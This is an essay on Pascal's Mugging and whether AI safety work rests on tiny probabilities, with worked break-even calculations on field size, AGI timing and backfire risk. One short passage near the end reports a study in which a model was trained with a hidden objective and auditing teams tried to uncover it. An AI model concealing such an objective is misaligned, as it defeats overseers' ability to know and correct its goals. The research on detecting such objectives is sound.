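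One skeptic cited Ada Lovelace, who warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's proposed Analytical Engine could do. Another century passed before engineers completed ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer. The example is a good reason for caution about forecasts for the next five years. But it counts against a very low probability over two centuries, since anyone in 1843 who gave such a computer less than a 1% chance within two hundred years would have been badly wrong.

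The skeptics are right that ignorance alone doesn't set a minimum probability. Suppose you have no idea which town the first person to live to 150 will be born in. You can't give every town at least 1%, because there are far more than a hundred towns and the total can't exceed 100%. Your ignorance is the reason to give each town a tiny probability. A rule that gives at least 1% to every possibility nobody can refute would also apply to countless religious prophecies and conspiracy theories that contradict one another.

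A minimum probability for AGI therefore has to come from evidence about AGI itself. Human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible, thousands of researchers are trying to build it with enormous resources, and their systems have improved very quickly.

Disagreement among experts is also evidence, although its weight depends on who disagrees. A skeptic who has found a flaw in every argument for AGI may have made a mistake. Suppose she is 95% sure that her reasoning is sound and AGI will not arrive. If her reasoning is flawed, she gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2226. Her overall probability should then be 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%. For that probability to be below 1% with the same 60% estimate, she must be more than 98% sure that her reasoning is sound.

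We will not soon learn from experience whether such confidence is justified. If one person gives AGI a 2% chance in the next decade and another gives it 0.002%, ten years without AGI are almost equally likely on both views, so that outcome would give neither person much reason to change their mind.

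## How small a probability must be to count as Pascal's Mugging

The best-known version of Pascal's Mugging uses a probability 100 trillion times smaller than 1%. Someone who gives AGI only a 1% chance of arriving by 2226 may still feel that any argument based on so small a probability is a Pascal's Mugging. Most of the dispute about AI concerns probabilities between these two.

### A threat that outgrows its improbability

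Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). He imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, each extra arrow repeats the operation before it. 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

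The number is enormous but takes little space to write down. Solomonoff induction, a formal method of setting priors, halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose the stranger's story takes 1,000 bits, which gives it a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. Adding another arrow might take ten more bits and make the story a thousand times less probable, but it would multiply the number of victims by vastly more than a thousand. The expected number of deaths therefore rises even as the story becomes less probable.

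Most people would laugh at the threat and walk away. Yudkowsky worried that an AI strictly following the calculation would let such threats override everything else. He had no solution, but said he would rather question his grasp of rationality than pay the five dollars.

The problem resembles Pascal's Wager, but with finite stakes. Pascal argued for belief in God because the possible reward is infinite. A common reply is that other gods might punish belief, so the infinite rewards and punishments cancel out. With finite stakes, they cancel only if the probabilities match exactly. One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that paying the stranger might be as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would suggest, and that with stakes this large, even a slight tendency is enough to favor paying.

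### The arithmetic of the wallet

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the puzzle into a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger first offers to repay the contents of Pascal's wallet many times over. Pascal sees perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times his money, but a much smaller chance of getting back 2,000 times his money, since he doubts that the mugger has that much. At this stage Pascal can still refuse, because he finds larger promises less believable.

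The mugger then claims that he can magically provide any finite amount of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that he has this power and will keep his promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days for it:

Expected gain = 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal hands over the wallet. Three assumptions make the deal look good:

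- Value adds up without limit. Pascal thinks 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, however many he already has, and he is not averse to risk. If no reward could be worth more than a trillion days, the offer would be worth at most 0.0001 of a day.
- No probability is too small to count. If Pascal ignored anything below one in a trillion, the offer would be worth nothing.
- The probability does not fall in step with the promise. An offer of 10¹⁶ days would only break even. If raising it a hundredfold also made it a hundred times less believable, it would still only break even.

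### Reckless or timid

Dropping one of these assumptions is harder than it seems, because of what follows from doing so. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. He then keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

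| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 1 followed by 693 zeros | 50% |
| 4,603 | 1 followed by 4,603 zeros | 1% |
| 13,809 | 1 followed by 13,809 zeros | 1 in a million |
| 36,823 | 1 followed by 36,823 zeros | 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

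Each trade looks good on its own, but someone who accepts all 50,000 gives up a certain year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

There are only three ways to respond. A *timid* person refuses one of the trades, and so must hold that at some point no increase in the reward, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability. A *reckless* person accepts every trade, and so will give up any certain good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something good enough. The third option is to deny transitivity, the principle that if the third ticket is better than the second and the second is better than the first, then the third is better than the first.

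The proof works for any certain reward and any tiny probability p, not only the devil's numbers. If you are never timid, some larger reward will always justify a slight drop in probability. A finite number of slight drops takes you from certainty to p. By transitivity, a p chance of the final reward is better than the original certain reward, which is recklessness.

Beckstead and Thomas find all three options hard to accept. They add that even a little doubt may make someone reckless. If you give some credence to a theory on which value has no limit, and you handle uncertainty between moral theories by maximizing expected utility, that theory will dominate your decisions whenever the stakes are large enough.

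### The price of each response

One response to Pascal's Mugging is to put an upper limit on utility, the number a decision-maker assigns to an outcome to show how good it is. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require such a limit, so this response is orthodox. To protect Pascal from the mugger, the limit must be below the value of 10¹⁶ happy days.

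Choices near the limit become strange. In an earlier version of their paper, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) compare two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close to the limit, the first gamble is better, because the extra hour of misery outweighs all the extra years.

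A limit on value can also favor long shots. Historians in a utopia might be nearly sure that the past was good too. If they are right, the world is already close to the limit, so helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. It could then be better to choose an action that helps only a few people, and only in the unlikely event that the historians are wrong.

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the same thing in the early eighteenth century. The philosopher Nicholas Smith holds the weaker view that rational people may do this but don't have to.

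Whether a probability is small enough to ignore depends on how narrowly we define the event. Kosonen gives the example of an asteroid causing human extinction between 1 and 2 p.m. on January 4, 2055. If we divide the future this finely, every possible disaster has a probability small enough to ignore. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) lists this dependence as a drawback of ignoring small probabilities.

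A better version ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, so dividing outcomes more finely makes no difference. But the threshold still matters far too much. Improving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than improving one life with a probability just above it. And if the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a mugger can still take your wallet by persuading you that his chance of delivering is 1.1 in 100,000.

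Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule for ignoring small probabilities either leads back to reckless choices or produces circular preferences. Kosonen shows that even the better versions of these rules leave people open to a "money pump", a series of trades that each look reasonable but together guarantee a loss.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested making the probability of a mugger's claim fall as the number of people at stake rises. According to an explanation of his idea on the discussion forum LessWrong, only one person in N can be in a position to decide the fate of N others who have no such power in return. We should therefore divide the prior probability of such a claim by about N, so the mugger gains nothing by threatening more people.

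Ordinary evidence can overcome a moderate penalty. A claim to control weapons that could kill a billion people would start with a probability of about one in a billion, but an election result and a military briefing could make it believable. No evidence that a person could gather in a lifetime would overcome a penalty of 3↑↑↑↑3, even if the claim were true. The penalty gives less protection when the mugger offers the happy days to Pascal alone because, as Kosonen points out, it is less surprising that someone has great control over their own future.

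Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who reminds Pascal that nobody can judge such tiny probabilities accurately. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal cannot tell them apart. The average is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If he guesses 10⁻¹⁶ and the mugger offers what then looks like a 50% profit, the deal is really worth only 0.75 of a day, so he should refuse.

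If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, however, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much to make the deal look equally good. The deal's true expected value is then about 7,500 days, so Pascal should accept the offer from the mugger who seems *less* honest. Allowing for mistakes is sensible, and in Russell's more realistic model it often means scaling estimates down by a factor of hundreds or more. But the mugger can still succeed by making a large enough offer.

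A reckless person, who accepts the conclusion and pays the mugger, can keep every other principle mentioned so far, except some plausible ones about infinite series of gambles. The problem arises when a reward might be infinite. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that such a person should in practice spend their life chasing tiny chances of infinite value, because nobody can be completely sure that it is out of reach. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who could build a utopia but spend nearly everything on an endless search for infinite value, even though they are almost certain it is impossible.

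### Risks that people already act on

Every response to Pascal's Mugging has serious drawbacks, so the theory provides no agreed cut-off. Everyday practice is a better guide to where the problem starts, because people routinely guard against very unlikely events without feeling tricked.

Most people would call it responsible to take precautions against some very unlikely disasters. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and airliners can fly and land on the remaining engine, but pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before every takeoff. The chance that a failed engine causes a fatal crash is below one in a million per flight, and a single rehearsal or briefing reduces it only slightly. Plausibly, around one building in a million collapses each year, partly because engineers and inspectors work to keep the rate that low.

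Voting involves even smaller probabilities. In a close election with 100 million voters, one vote might have a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the result. If the better government is worth $100 to each of 100 million people, the vote has an expected value of $100 to the country. In an election ten times larger, the chance would be ten times smaller and the total benefit ten times larger, so the expected value would stay the same. It would be odd to count voting as Pascal's Mugging in the larger country only because the probability is smaller.

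Small risks also add up. Crossing a road without looking carries about an 8 in a million chance of injury, on rough British figures. Someone who ignored risks of that size and crossed one road this way every day for 70 years would have about an 18% chance of being injured at least once. A probability threshold therefore has to apply to a whole policy rather than to each crossing, and the same reasoning applies to thousands of people who each slightly reduce a shared risk.

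*Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seat belt is reasonable but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff. Wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, while giving up a career or a fortune is a large sacrifice. Examples like the seat belt show that a one-in-a-million chance is not too small to consider, but not how much anyone should give up for it.

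The source of a probability matters as well as its size. Airlines have records of millions of flights, and astronomers can estimate very small asteroid risks from observations, but Bostrom's Pascal made up 10⁻¹⁶ on the spot and could easily have been wrong by a factor of a thousand. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* similarly distinguishes low objective chances from low credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world is. Only the epistemic defense of rounding down concerns the second kind. On that view, a well-measured probability of one in a billion could deserve more attention than an invented probability of one in a million.

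### AGI on the same scale

Proposed thresholds differ enormously. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, which was then a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, because reasonable people ignored that risk. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day, a difference he thought would worry no one. Monton's own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he treats 50 tails in a row from a fair coin as something that will not happen. He thinks each person may choose a different threshold, within reason.

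| Probability | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 80% | AGI before 2100, according to the median LEAP expert |
| 35% | AGI within 200 more years, from Davidson's central first-trial probability |
| 1% | AGI by 2226, according to an extreme skeptic |
| 0.4% | AGI by 2043, according to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders |
| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon's threshold |
| 1 in 144,768 | Condorcet's threshold |
| 1 in a million | Upper estimate for a fatal crash caused by engine failure, per flight |
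| 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton's threshold |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) | Bostrom's mugger keeping his promise |

If a line one millimeter long stood for a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, the line for one in a million would be 10,000 kilometers long, and the line for 1% would be 100 million kilometers long, about two-thirds of the distance to the Sun.

All the AGI estimates in the table are above every proposed threshold, including the estimate from two authors who set out to show that AGI is very unlikely by 2043. An estimate below the thresholds would require extraordinary confidence. In Davidson's basic formula, a one-in-a-million chance of AGI within 200 more years requires a first-trial probability of about 1 in 200 million. Someone who chose that figure in 1956 would have expected an even chance of success only after 200 million years of research. For a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of AGI within the same period,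 the wait would be more than 100 million times the age of the universe. An estimate could also fall below the thresholds if the forecaster were almost completely certain that AGI is impossible or that something will prevent it.

The chance of a catastrophe is smaller than the chance of AGI, but usually not small enough to count as Pascal's Mugging. Kosonen cites Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, within a hundred years. She also cites a deliberately conservative figure of at least 1 in 1,000. Our extreme skeptic reaches the same 1 in 1,000 by giving AGI a 1% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. That is still ten times Buffon's threshold. Kosonen concludes that ignoring tiny probabilities gives no reason to ignore extinction risk as a whole, although one person's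 chance of preventing extinction is far smaller and needs a separate calculation.

### A mugging built from existential risk

Even so, reasoning about existential risk can turn into a mugging. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organization is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The stranger says the brewery that makes the pub's ale also develops vaccines but is £2 short on its electricity bill, so buying the stranger a pint will save the world.

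Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the plague is real and, if it is, a one-in-a-million chance that the pint makes the difference. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁵. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and support about 10¹⁶ future lives, so the pint saves an expected ten lives. Pascal objects that humanity will almost certainly die out early for some other reason. Even with a 99% chance of that, the pint saves an expected tenth of a life, which is very good value for £2.

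This mugger doesn't have to claim magical powers, because the vast payoff comes from ordinary estimates of how long humanity could last. The problem also arises without him, since even Pascal's choice of grocery store might affect human survival. Driving to one store could cause a collision with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war, and the other store's bright orange packaging might make a future leader slightly more aggressive. Pascal hopes that these effects cancel out, but the mugger replies that they are unlikely to cancel exactly. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, a difference of 10⁻¹⁶ in the chance of extinction is worth one expected life, which far outweighs the price of groceries.

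Monton's threshold does not help, since 10⁻¹⁵ is about twice that size. Buffon's would help, but it has the drawbacks already described. Pascal could count only the roughly eight billion people alive today, which would lower the value of the pint to 0.000008 of a life, but he would have to give no weight to future generations.

He could also question his own figures. Strangers can invent stories like this endlessly, so one in a million is a generous estimate for the £2 electricity bill. At one in a trillion, the pint would save only 0.00001 of a life. Unlike Bostrom's mugger, this one cannot simply promise more, because the payoff depends on how many people could live in the future. But some estimates of that number are as high as 10²⁴, which would make the pint worth buying even at one in a trillion.

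Another reply is to keep maximizing expected value but consider other uses for the £2. Kosonen notes that giving the money to an organization that works on existential risk would probably protect humanity's future better than buying a stranger a drink. Similarly, time spent working on existential risk would probably do more good than time spent wondering which store is less likely to end the world. This gives Pascal a reason not to buy the pint, but he would still have to devote everything he can spare to existential risk, however small the chance that he makes a difference.

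Taking AI risk seriously without worrying about orange packaging requires a reason to treat the two differently. The best available reason is that people can investigate AI risk by testing what AI systems do, comparing forecasts with results and revising their estimates. Pascal has no way to find out which store is safer.

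## How the estimate changes the value of safety work

Even someone who is sure that AGI is coming has to ask how much one more researcher or donation would reduce the danger. When critics and defenders of AI charities argued about Pascal's Mugging in 2015, they disagreed more about the work's chance of success than about the chance of AGI.

### The exchange of 2015

That summer Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, went to a conference on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. He expected to hear about malaria nets, but most people wanted to talk about AI. Several told him that even a tiny chance of reducing AI risk was worth more than fighting poverty, because so many people could live in the future.

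Their numbers came from Bostrom, who had estimated that the future could hold 10⁵⁴ years of human life, or 10⁵² lives of a century each, if people settle other star systems and learn to run human minds on computers. Give that estimate only a 1% chance of being right, and reduce the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. The result is still enormous:

10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ expected lives saved

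Matthews objected that people were making up the probabilities. A $1,000 donation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded, might reduce the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, or by only about 10⁻⁶⁶. With 10⁵² lives at stake, the first figure means 10³⁵ expected lives saved and the second means far less than one. Matthews said that the argument depends on telling these cases apart, and that nobody understands AI well enough to do so. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) reprints a passage in which he compares the argument to a wizard's offer to save humanity with a $10 spell.

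Alexander (2015), in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, replied that we can rule out a chance as low as 10⁻⁶⁶ that a donation would work. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado sweeps him into the air, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. That day's newspaper reports a tied election between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, and the researcher has just won the lottery for the second time in a row. Alexander multiplied rough probabilities for these events and got 10⁻⁶⁵. A donation with a 10⁻⁶⁶ chance of working would be one-tenth as likely to save us as that series of coincidences.

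Alexander added that the argument from future lives applies equally to asteroids, a risk astronomers know fairly well. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* puts the chance of a "planet killer" between one in a million and one in ten million per century, yet most people are glad that somebody watches for such asteroids.

This reply rules out Matthews's lower number but doesn't support the higher one. A risk reduction of only 10⁻¹⁷ would still be below even Monton's very low threshold for probabilities worth considering. Also, 10⁻⁶⁶ is less absurd as a *net* effect than as the chance of an event. If a donation has a one-in-a-million chance of helping and almost the same chance of doing harm, the difference between the two can be arbitrarily small.

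Carey (2015), in *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, objected that Matthews gave reasons to be unsure whether AI is possible and whether it would be dangerous, then treated that uncertainty as if it could justify a probability like 10⁻⁵⁰. Carey thought such doubtful claims should have probabilities closer to 50%. That may be reasonable for "AI is possible", but not for "this donation prevents a catastrophe", which requires several doubtful claims to all be true.

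### Wiblin's chain

Robert Wiblin thought the whole dispute missed why people worked on AI safety. Most of them did not think their chances were tiny. He described what such a person might believe:

- People have a 10% chance of creating superintelligence within 100 years.
- If people work on the safety problem harder and earlier, they have a 30% chance of solving it.
- A team of five who start now and work on it for their whole careers would contribute 1% of that, or 0.3 percentage points.

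The team's chance of making the difference is then 0.1 × 0.003, or 0.03%, which is 0.006% for each of its five members. As a rough check, Wiblin noted that five people would have increased the effort on the problem by about 20%, which implies that only about 25 people were working on it.

No enormous payoff appears anywhere in this chain. It also stops short of a catastrophe, since it gives the chance that the team makes advanced AI safer, not the chance that AI would otherwise have killed anyone. Changing only the first number gives these results:

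| Chance of superintelligence | Team's chance of making the difference | Each member's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 333,000 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 1% | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 170,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 420 | 1 in 2,100 |

The last row uses the LEAP experts' 80% estimate for AGI before 2100, on the assumption that superintelligence would soon follow. Even in the first row, each member's chance is within the range Wiblin gave for a volunteer swinging a US presidential election, which Carey quotes as 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million.

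However, the table keeps the team's contribution at 0.3 percentage points, which assumes a field of 25 people. The field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, and a commenter on *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* puts it at roughly 2,000. Adding five people to 2,000 increases the effort by 0.25%, compared with 20% for a field of 25. If equal percentage increases are equally useful, the team's contribution is now 80 times smaller. With an 80% chance of superintelligence, the team then has a 1 in 33,000 chance of making the difference, the same as the table gives for a 1% chance of superintelligence and a field of 25.

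That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Researchers in 2015 had no powerful models to experiment on and few experienced colleagues to learn from, so a newcomer may achieve more today. But earlier researchers may already have made the easiest discoveries.

### A break-even case for people now alive

To find out whether such a chance is worth paying for, we can leave future generations out and compare the work with another way of saving lives. Every input here is illustrative:

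| Illustrative input | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of five researchers for forty years, at $200,000 each a year | $40 million |
| Cost of saving one life in some other way | $5,000 |
| Team's addition to the chance of solving the problem before AGI | 0.3 percentage points |
| Chance that AGI kills everyone if the problem is still unsolved | 5% |
| People now alive | 8 billion |

Spent elsewhere, $40 million would save 8,000 lives. If AGI were certain, the team would save 0.003 × 0.05 × 8 billion, or 1.2 million lives in expectation. The work therefore does more good than the alternative if the chance of AGI is above

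8,000 / 1,200,000 ≈ 0.7%

On these inputs, only an extreme skeptic about AGI would turn the team down. The $5,000 figure is realistic. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates in *Our Top Charities* (2025) that its recommended programs save a life for $3,500 (vitamin A supplements) to $5,500 (malaria nets). Using $3,500 instead raises the break-even chance only to about 1%.

The size of the field matters far more:

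| People already in the field | Team's addition, in percentage points | Break-even chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.3 | 0.7% |
| 1,100 | 0.0068 | 29% |
| 2,000 | 0.0038 | 53% |
| 2,500 | 0.003 | 67% |

In the last row the team's effect is 100 times smaller than in the first, and someone who gives AGI a 50% chance should prefer malaria nets. The assumed 5% chance that AGI causes an existential catastrophe matters just as much. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that Ord gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2120 and a 20% chance of then causing an existential catastrophe. If we use 20% instead of 5%, the break-even chance of AGI for a field of 2,000 falls from 53% to 13%. If we use 1%, it rises to 267%, so the team would not be worth funding even if AGI were certain.

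Counting future people would change the result much more. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake instead of 8 billion, the 53% would fall to about 1 in 2 million, so almost any credence in AGI would justify the work. The worry about Pascal's Mugging would then return.

### Why the date matters

Safety work done today is likely to help less if AGI arrives in 2150 than if it arrives in 2040. Methods designed for present systems may not suit later ones, and later researchers will know more and have time to do the work themselves. Most people alive today will also have died by 2150, so safety work is worth less in a calculation that counts only benefits to them. Even if a global catastrophe were prevented as early as 2035, Shulman and Thornley calculate that only about 80% of the American life-years saved would belong to Americans alive in 2025.

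For example, take a 60% chance of AGI within 25 years, when today's work would have its full effect, and a 25% chance of AGI later, when it would have a tenth of that effect:

0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625

The later period accounts for nearly 30% of the chance of AGI but only 4% of the value of the work (0.025 out of 0.625). Multiplying by the two-century total of 85% therefore overstates the value and can reverse a decision. With 2,500 people in the field, the break-even chance was 67%. A donor who used 85% would fund the team, but the correct figure is 62.5%, which is below break-even.

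The value of safety work also depends on when AGI arrives. Ben and Carla, the imaginary forecasters, both gave a 90% chance of AGI by 2226, but Ben gave a 78% chance by 2046 and Carla gave 10%. Suppose today's work has its full effect if AGI arrives by 2046 and a tenth of that effect if it arrives between then and 2226. Weighting the probabilities by these effects gives 79% for Ben and 18% for Carla, so the same project is worth over four times as much on Ben's forecast.

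Very early arrival also reduces the value of safety work. If AGI comes in 2028, a team that planned to work for forty years will have finished a twentieth of its work and spent a twentieth of its money. The work may still be good value, but some research is useless until it is complete. Early work can also have lasting effects. If the team trains the people who will lead the field in 2060, a tenth may be too low a weight for the later period.

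### The chance of making a difference

A common defense of AI safety work is that the risk is too high for the case to be a Pascal's mugging, an argument that relies on a tiny chance of an enormous outcome. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people in the field put the chance of human extinction within ten years at 10%, 20% or 50%. The essay's own guess is 1%, about the chance that a person has red hair.

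Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that this defense relies on the wrong probability. He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is a one-in-a-bajillion chance that he is telling the truth, but he points out that the result will affect ten bajillion people. When you object that this sounds like Pascal's Mugging, he replies that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%.

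Even if hell is likely, that is not a convincing reason to hand over your wallet when doing so has only a minute chance of preventing it. The decision should depend on the difference-making probability, which is the chance that a particular action changes the outcome. We can't conclude from a forecast of AGI alone, however high, that this probability is large enough to justify safety work.

Thornley thinks a reader's chance of making a difference is large enough to justify work on AI safety. He argues that the situation is still unsettled and estimates that his readers are at most four acquaintances away from the presidents and company leaders who will make the important decisions. One commenter added that American politicians are easy to reach and that both parties distrust big technology companies. But hundreds of millions of people are about as close to a president, and most of them never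 change a president's mind. Thornley concludes only that a reader's chance is much better than one in a bajillion. That claim is easy to accept, but it doesn't help anyone choose a career.

With the illustrative inputs, including a field of 2,000 and the timing-weighted chance of 62.5%, the team's chance of preventing a catastrophe is 0.625 × 0.05 × 0.0000375, or about 1 in 850,000. Each member's chance is about 1 in 4 million, which is well below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 but within Wiblin's range for a campaign volunteer.

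If 10,000 people each reduce the risk by one in a million, together they reduce it by one percentage point. Giving wallets to Thornley's stranger doesn't add up in this way, because if he is lying, giving him 10,000 achieves no more than giving him one. AI safety work partly resembles both cases. Many small improvements can add up, but if everyone follows the same mistaken approach, all their efforts will fail.

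This makes the whole field a better investment than one more team. Growing from 25 people to 2,000 takes about 24 successive increases of 20%. If each adds 0.3 percentage points, the total is about seven points. At $8 million per career, that growth costs about $16 billion and saves an expected 18 million lives, or roughly $900 per life, compared with about $4,300 per life for one more team of five. A government deciding whether the world should have an AI safety field therefore faces a different calculation from a graduate deciding whether to join it, even if they agree about AGI.

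### Voting and medical research

Safety work makes a difference only if the outcome is close, just as a vote decides an election only if the result would otherwise be a tie. As Wiblin noted, the problem might turn out to be imaginary, easy or almost impossible, and in all of those cases an extra team would change little. A very high estimate of the danger can therefore be a reason for less hope in safety work, if the estimate rests on a belief that nobody can solve the problem.

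The comparison with voting has limits. Voting takes an hour, while safety research can take a career. We can also estimate the chance of a tie from past elections, but Wiblin's 0.3 percentage points is a guess. And some people vote to keep democracy working, which is worthwhile even if their vote never decides an election.

Medical research is a closer comparison because it can also take up a whole career. A scientist can spend forty years on cancer without finding a cure, and nobody calls that a Pascal's mugging. But cancer certainly exists, new treatments appear every year, and clinical trials can show whether they work. Even a modest drug saves some lives, so the value of a career doesn't depend on a single decisive event. Safety researchers also make partial progress, but they can't count how many catastrophes they have prevented.

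### Work that backfires

In 2015 Matthews also called AI safety work self-defeating, because the obvious way to study safety was to do more AI research, which could bring the danger closer. Carey answered that researchers could try to advance safety faster than capability, and that forecasting and political work carried less of this risk. He thought it would be odd if every approach made things worse.

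People worried about AI may have sped up its development. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj writes that Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique, which turned language models into useful assistants that companies could sell. People worried about AI also worked out early how predictably models improve with size, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one. Amodei pushed OpenAI to build larger models and later co-founded Anthropic. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* suggests that early safety advocates may also have started the AI race sooner by introducing DeepMind's founders to each other and helping OpenAI get started.

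We don't know how much of this would have happened anyway, as henryaj admits. But defenders have to apply that uncertainty to the benefits as well as the harms. If other people would soon have invented the techniques that sped AI up, they might also have invented the ones that made it safer.

Safety research can also do harm when it succeeds. *When is AI safety research harmful* points out that developers don't suffer all the harm from a catastrophe, so they will accept more risk than society should. For example, a company might release a system only if it sees less than a 10% chance of disaster. If the chance is 15% without safety research, the company waits. If safety research then lowers the chance to 8%, the company releases the system, and the public's risk rises from zero to 8%. But if the company would have released the system at 15%, the same research would have cut the risk almost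 in half. The value of the work therefore depends on what the company would have done without it.

Possible harm reduces the team's expected effect in the break-even calculation. If a project that has any effect is 70% likely to help and 30% likely to do equal harm, its expected effect is 40% of what it would be if it could only help. With a field of 25, the break-even chance of AGI rises from 0.7% to 1.7%, which hardly matters. With a field of 2,000, it rises from 53% to 133%, so no forecast of AGI could justify the team. If harm is more likely than help, a higher chance of AGI increases the expected harm. The commenter who estimated the size of the field expects some people's work to be harmful overall, but notes that everybody disagrees about whose.

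### Effects that are hard to measure

Matthews has since changed his mind about AI. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he calls it extremely obvious that he was wrong in 2015 to dismiss a technology that did not yet exist. He credits people he met at the conference with important work. Chris Olah more or less founded the study of how neural networks compute their answers, Amanda Askell shaped the personality of Anthropic's Claude models, and Buck Shlegeris founded the safety group Redwood Research. Matthews now works for the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

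He takes back his doubts about AI's importance and about the people who predicted it, but his essay does not revisit the probability that a donation makes a difference. Predicting a technology correctly does not make it safer. In the discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, one skeptic asked what the field had achieved that companies would not have done anyway. Customers want reliable products, so developers already have a reason to study how their models work and to check for bad behavior.

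Supporters pointed to government safety institutes, independent testing groups such as METR, and training programs that bring people into the field. Another commenter replied that these are intermediate steps, but the skeptic had asked whether they reduce the risk. A supporter answered that AI has not yet been powerful enough to cause such a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one.

Some research does produce measurable results on a small scale. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had access to the model's internals and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. The skeptic compared the experiment to killing cancer cells in a dish, which is easy and doesn't show that a treatment will work in a patient.

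Poor measurement also biases the choice between projects. A donor who picks the project with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* calls this the optimizer's curse and notes that it gets worse as the estimates get less certain. GiveWell bases its numbers on many high-quality trials, but no trial supports Wiblin's figure of 0.3 percentage points. So if malaria nets and the safety team have equal estimated value, the nets are probably better. A careful donor would reduce the safety team's estimate, perhaps by a lot, before comparing the two.

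### What else the money could do

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They consider a ten-year program against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion. They think it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting that benefit at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today.

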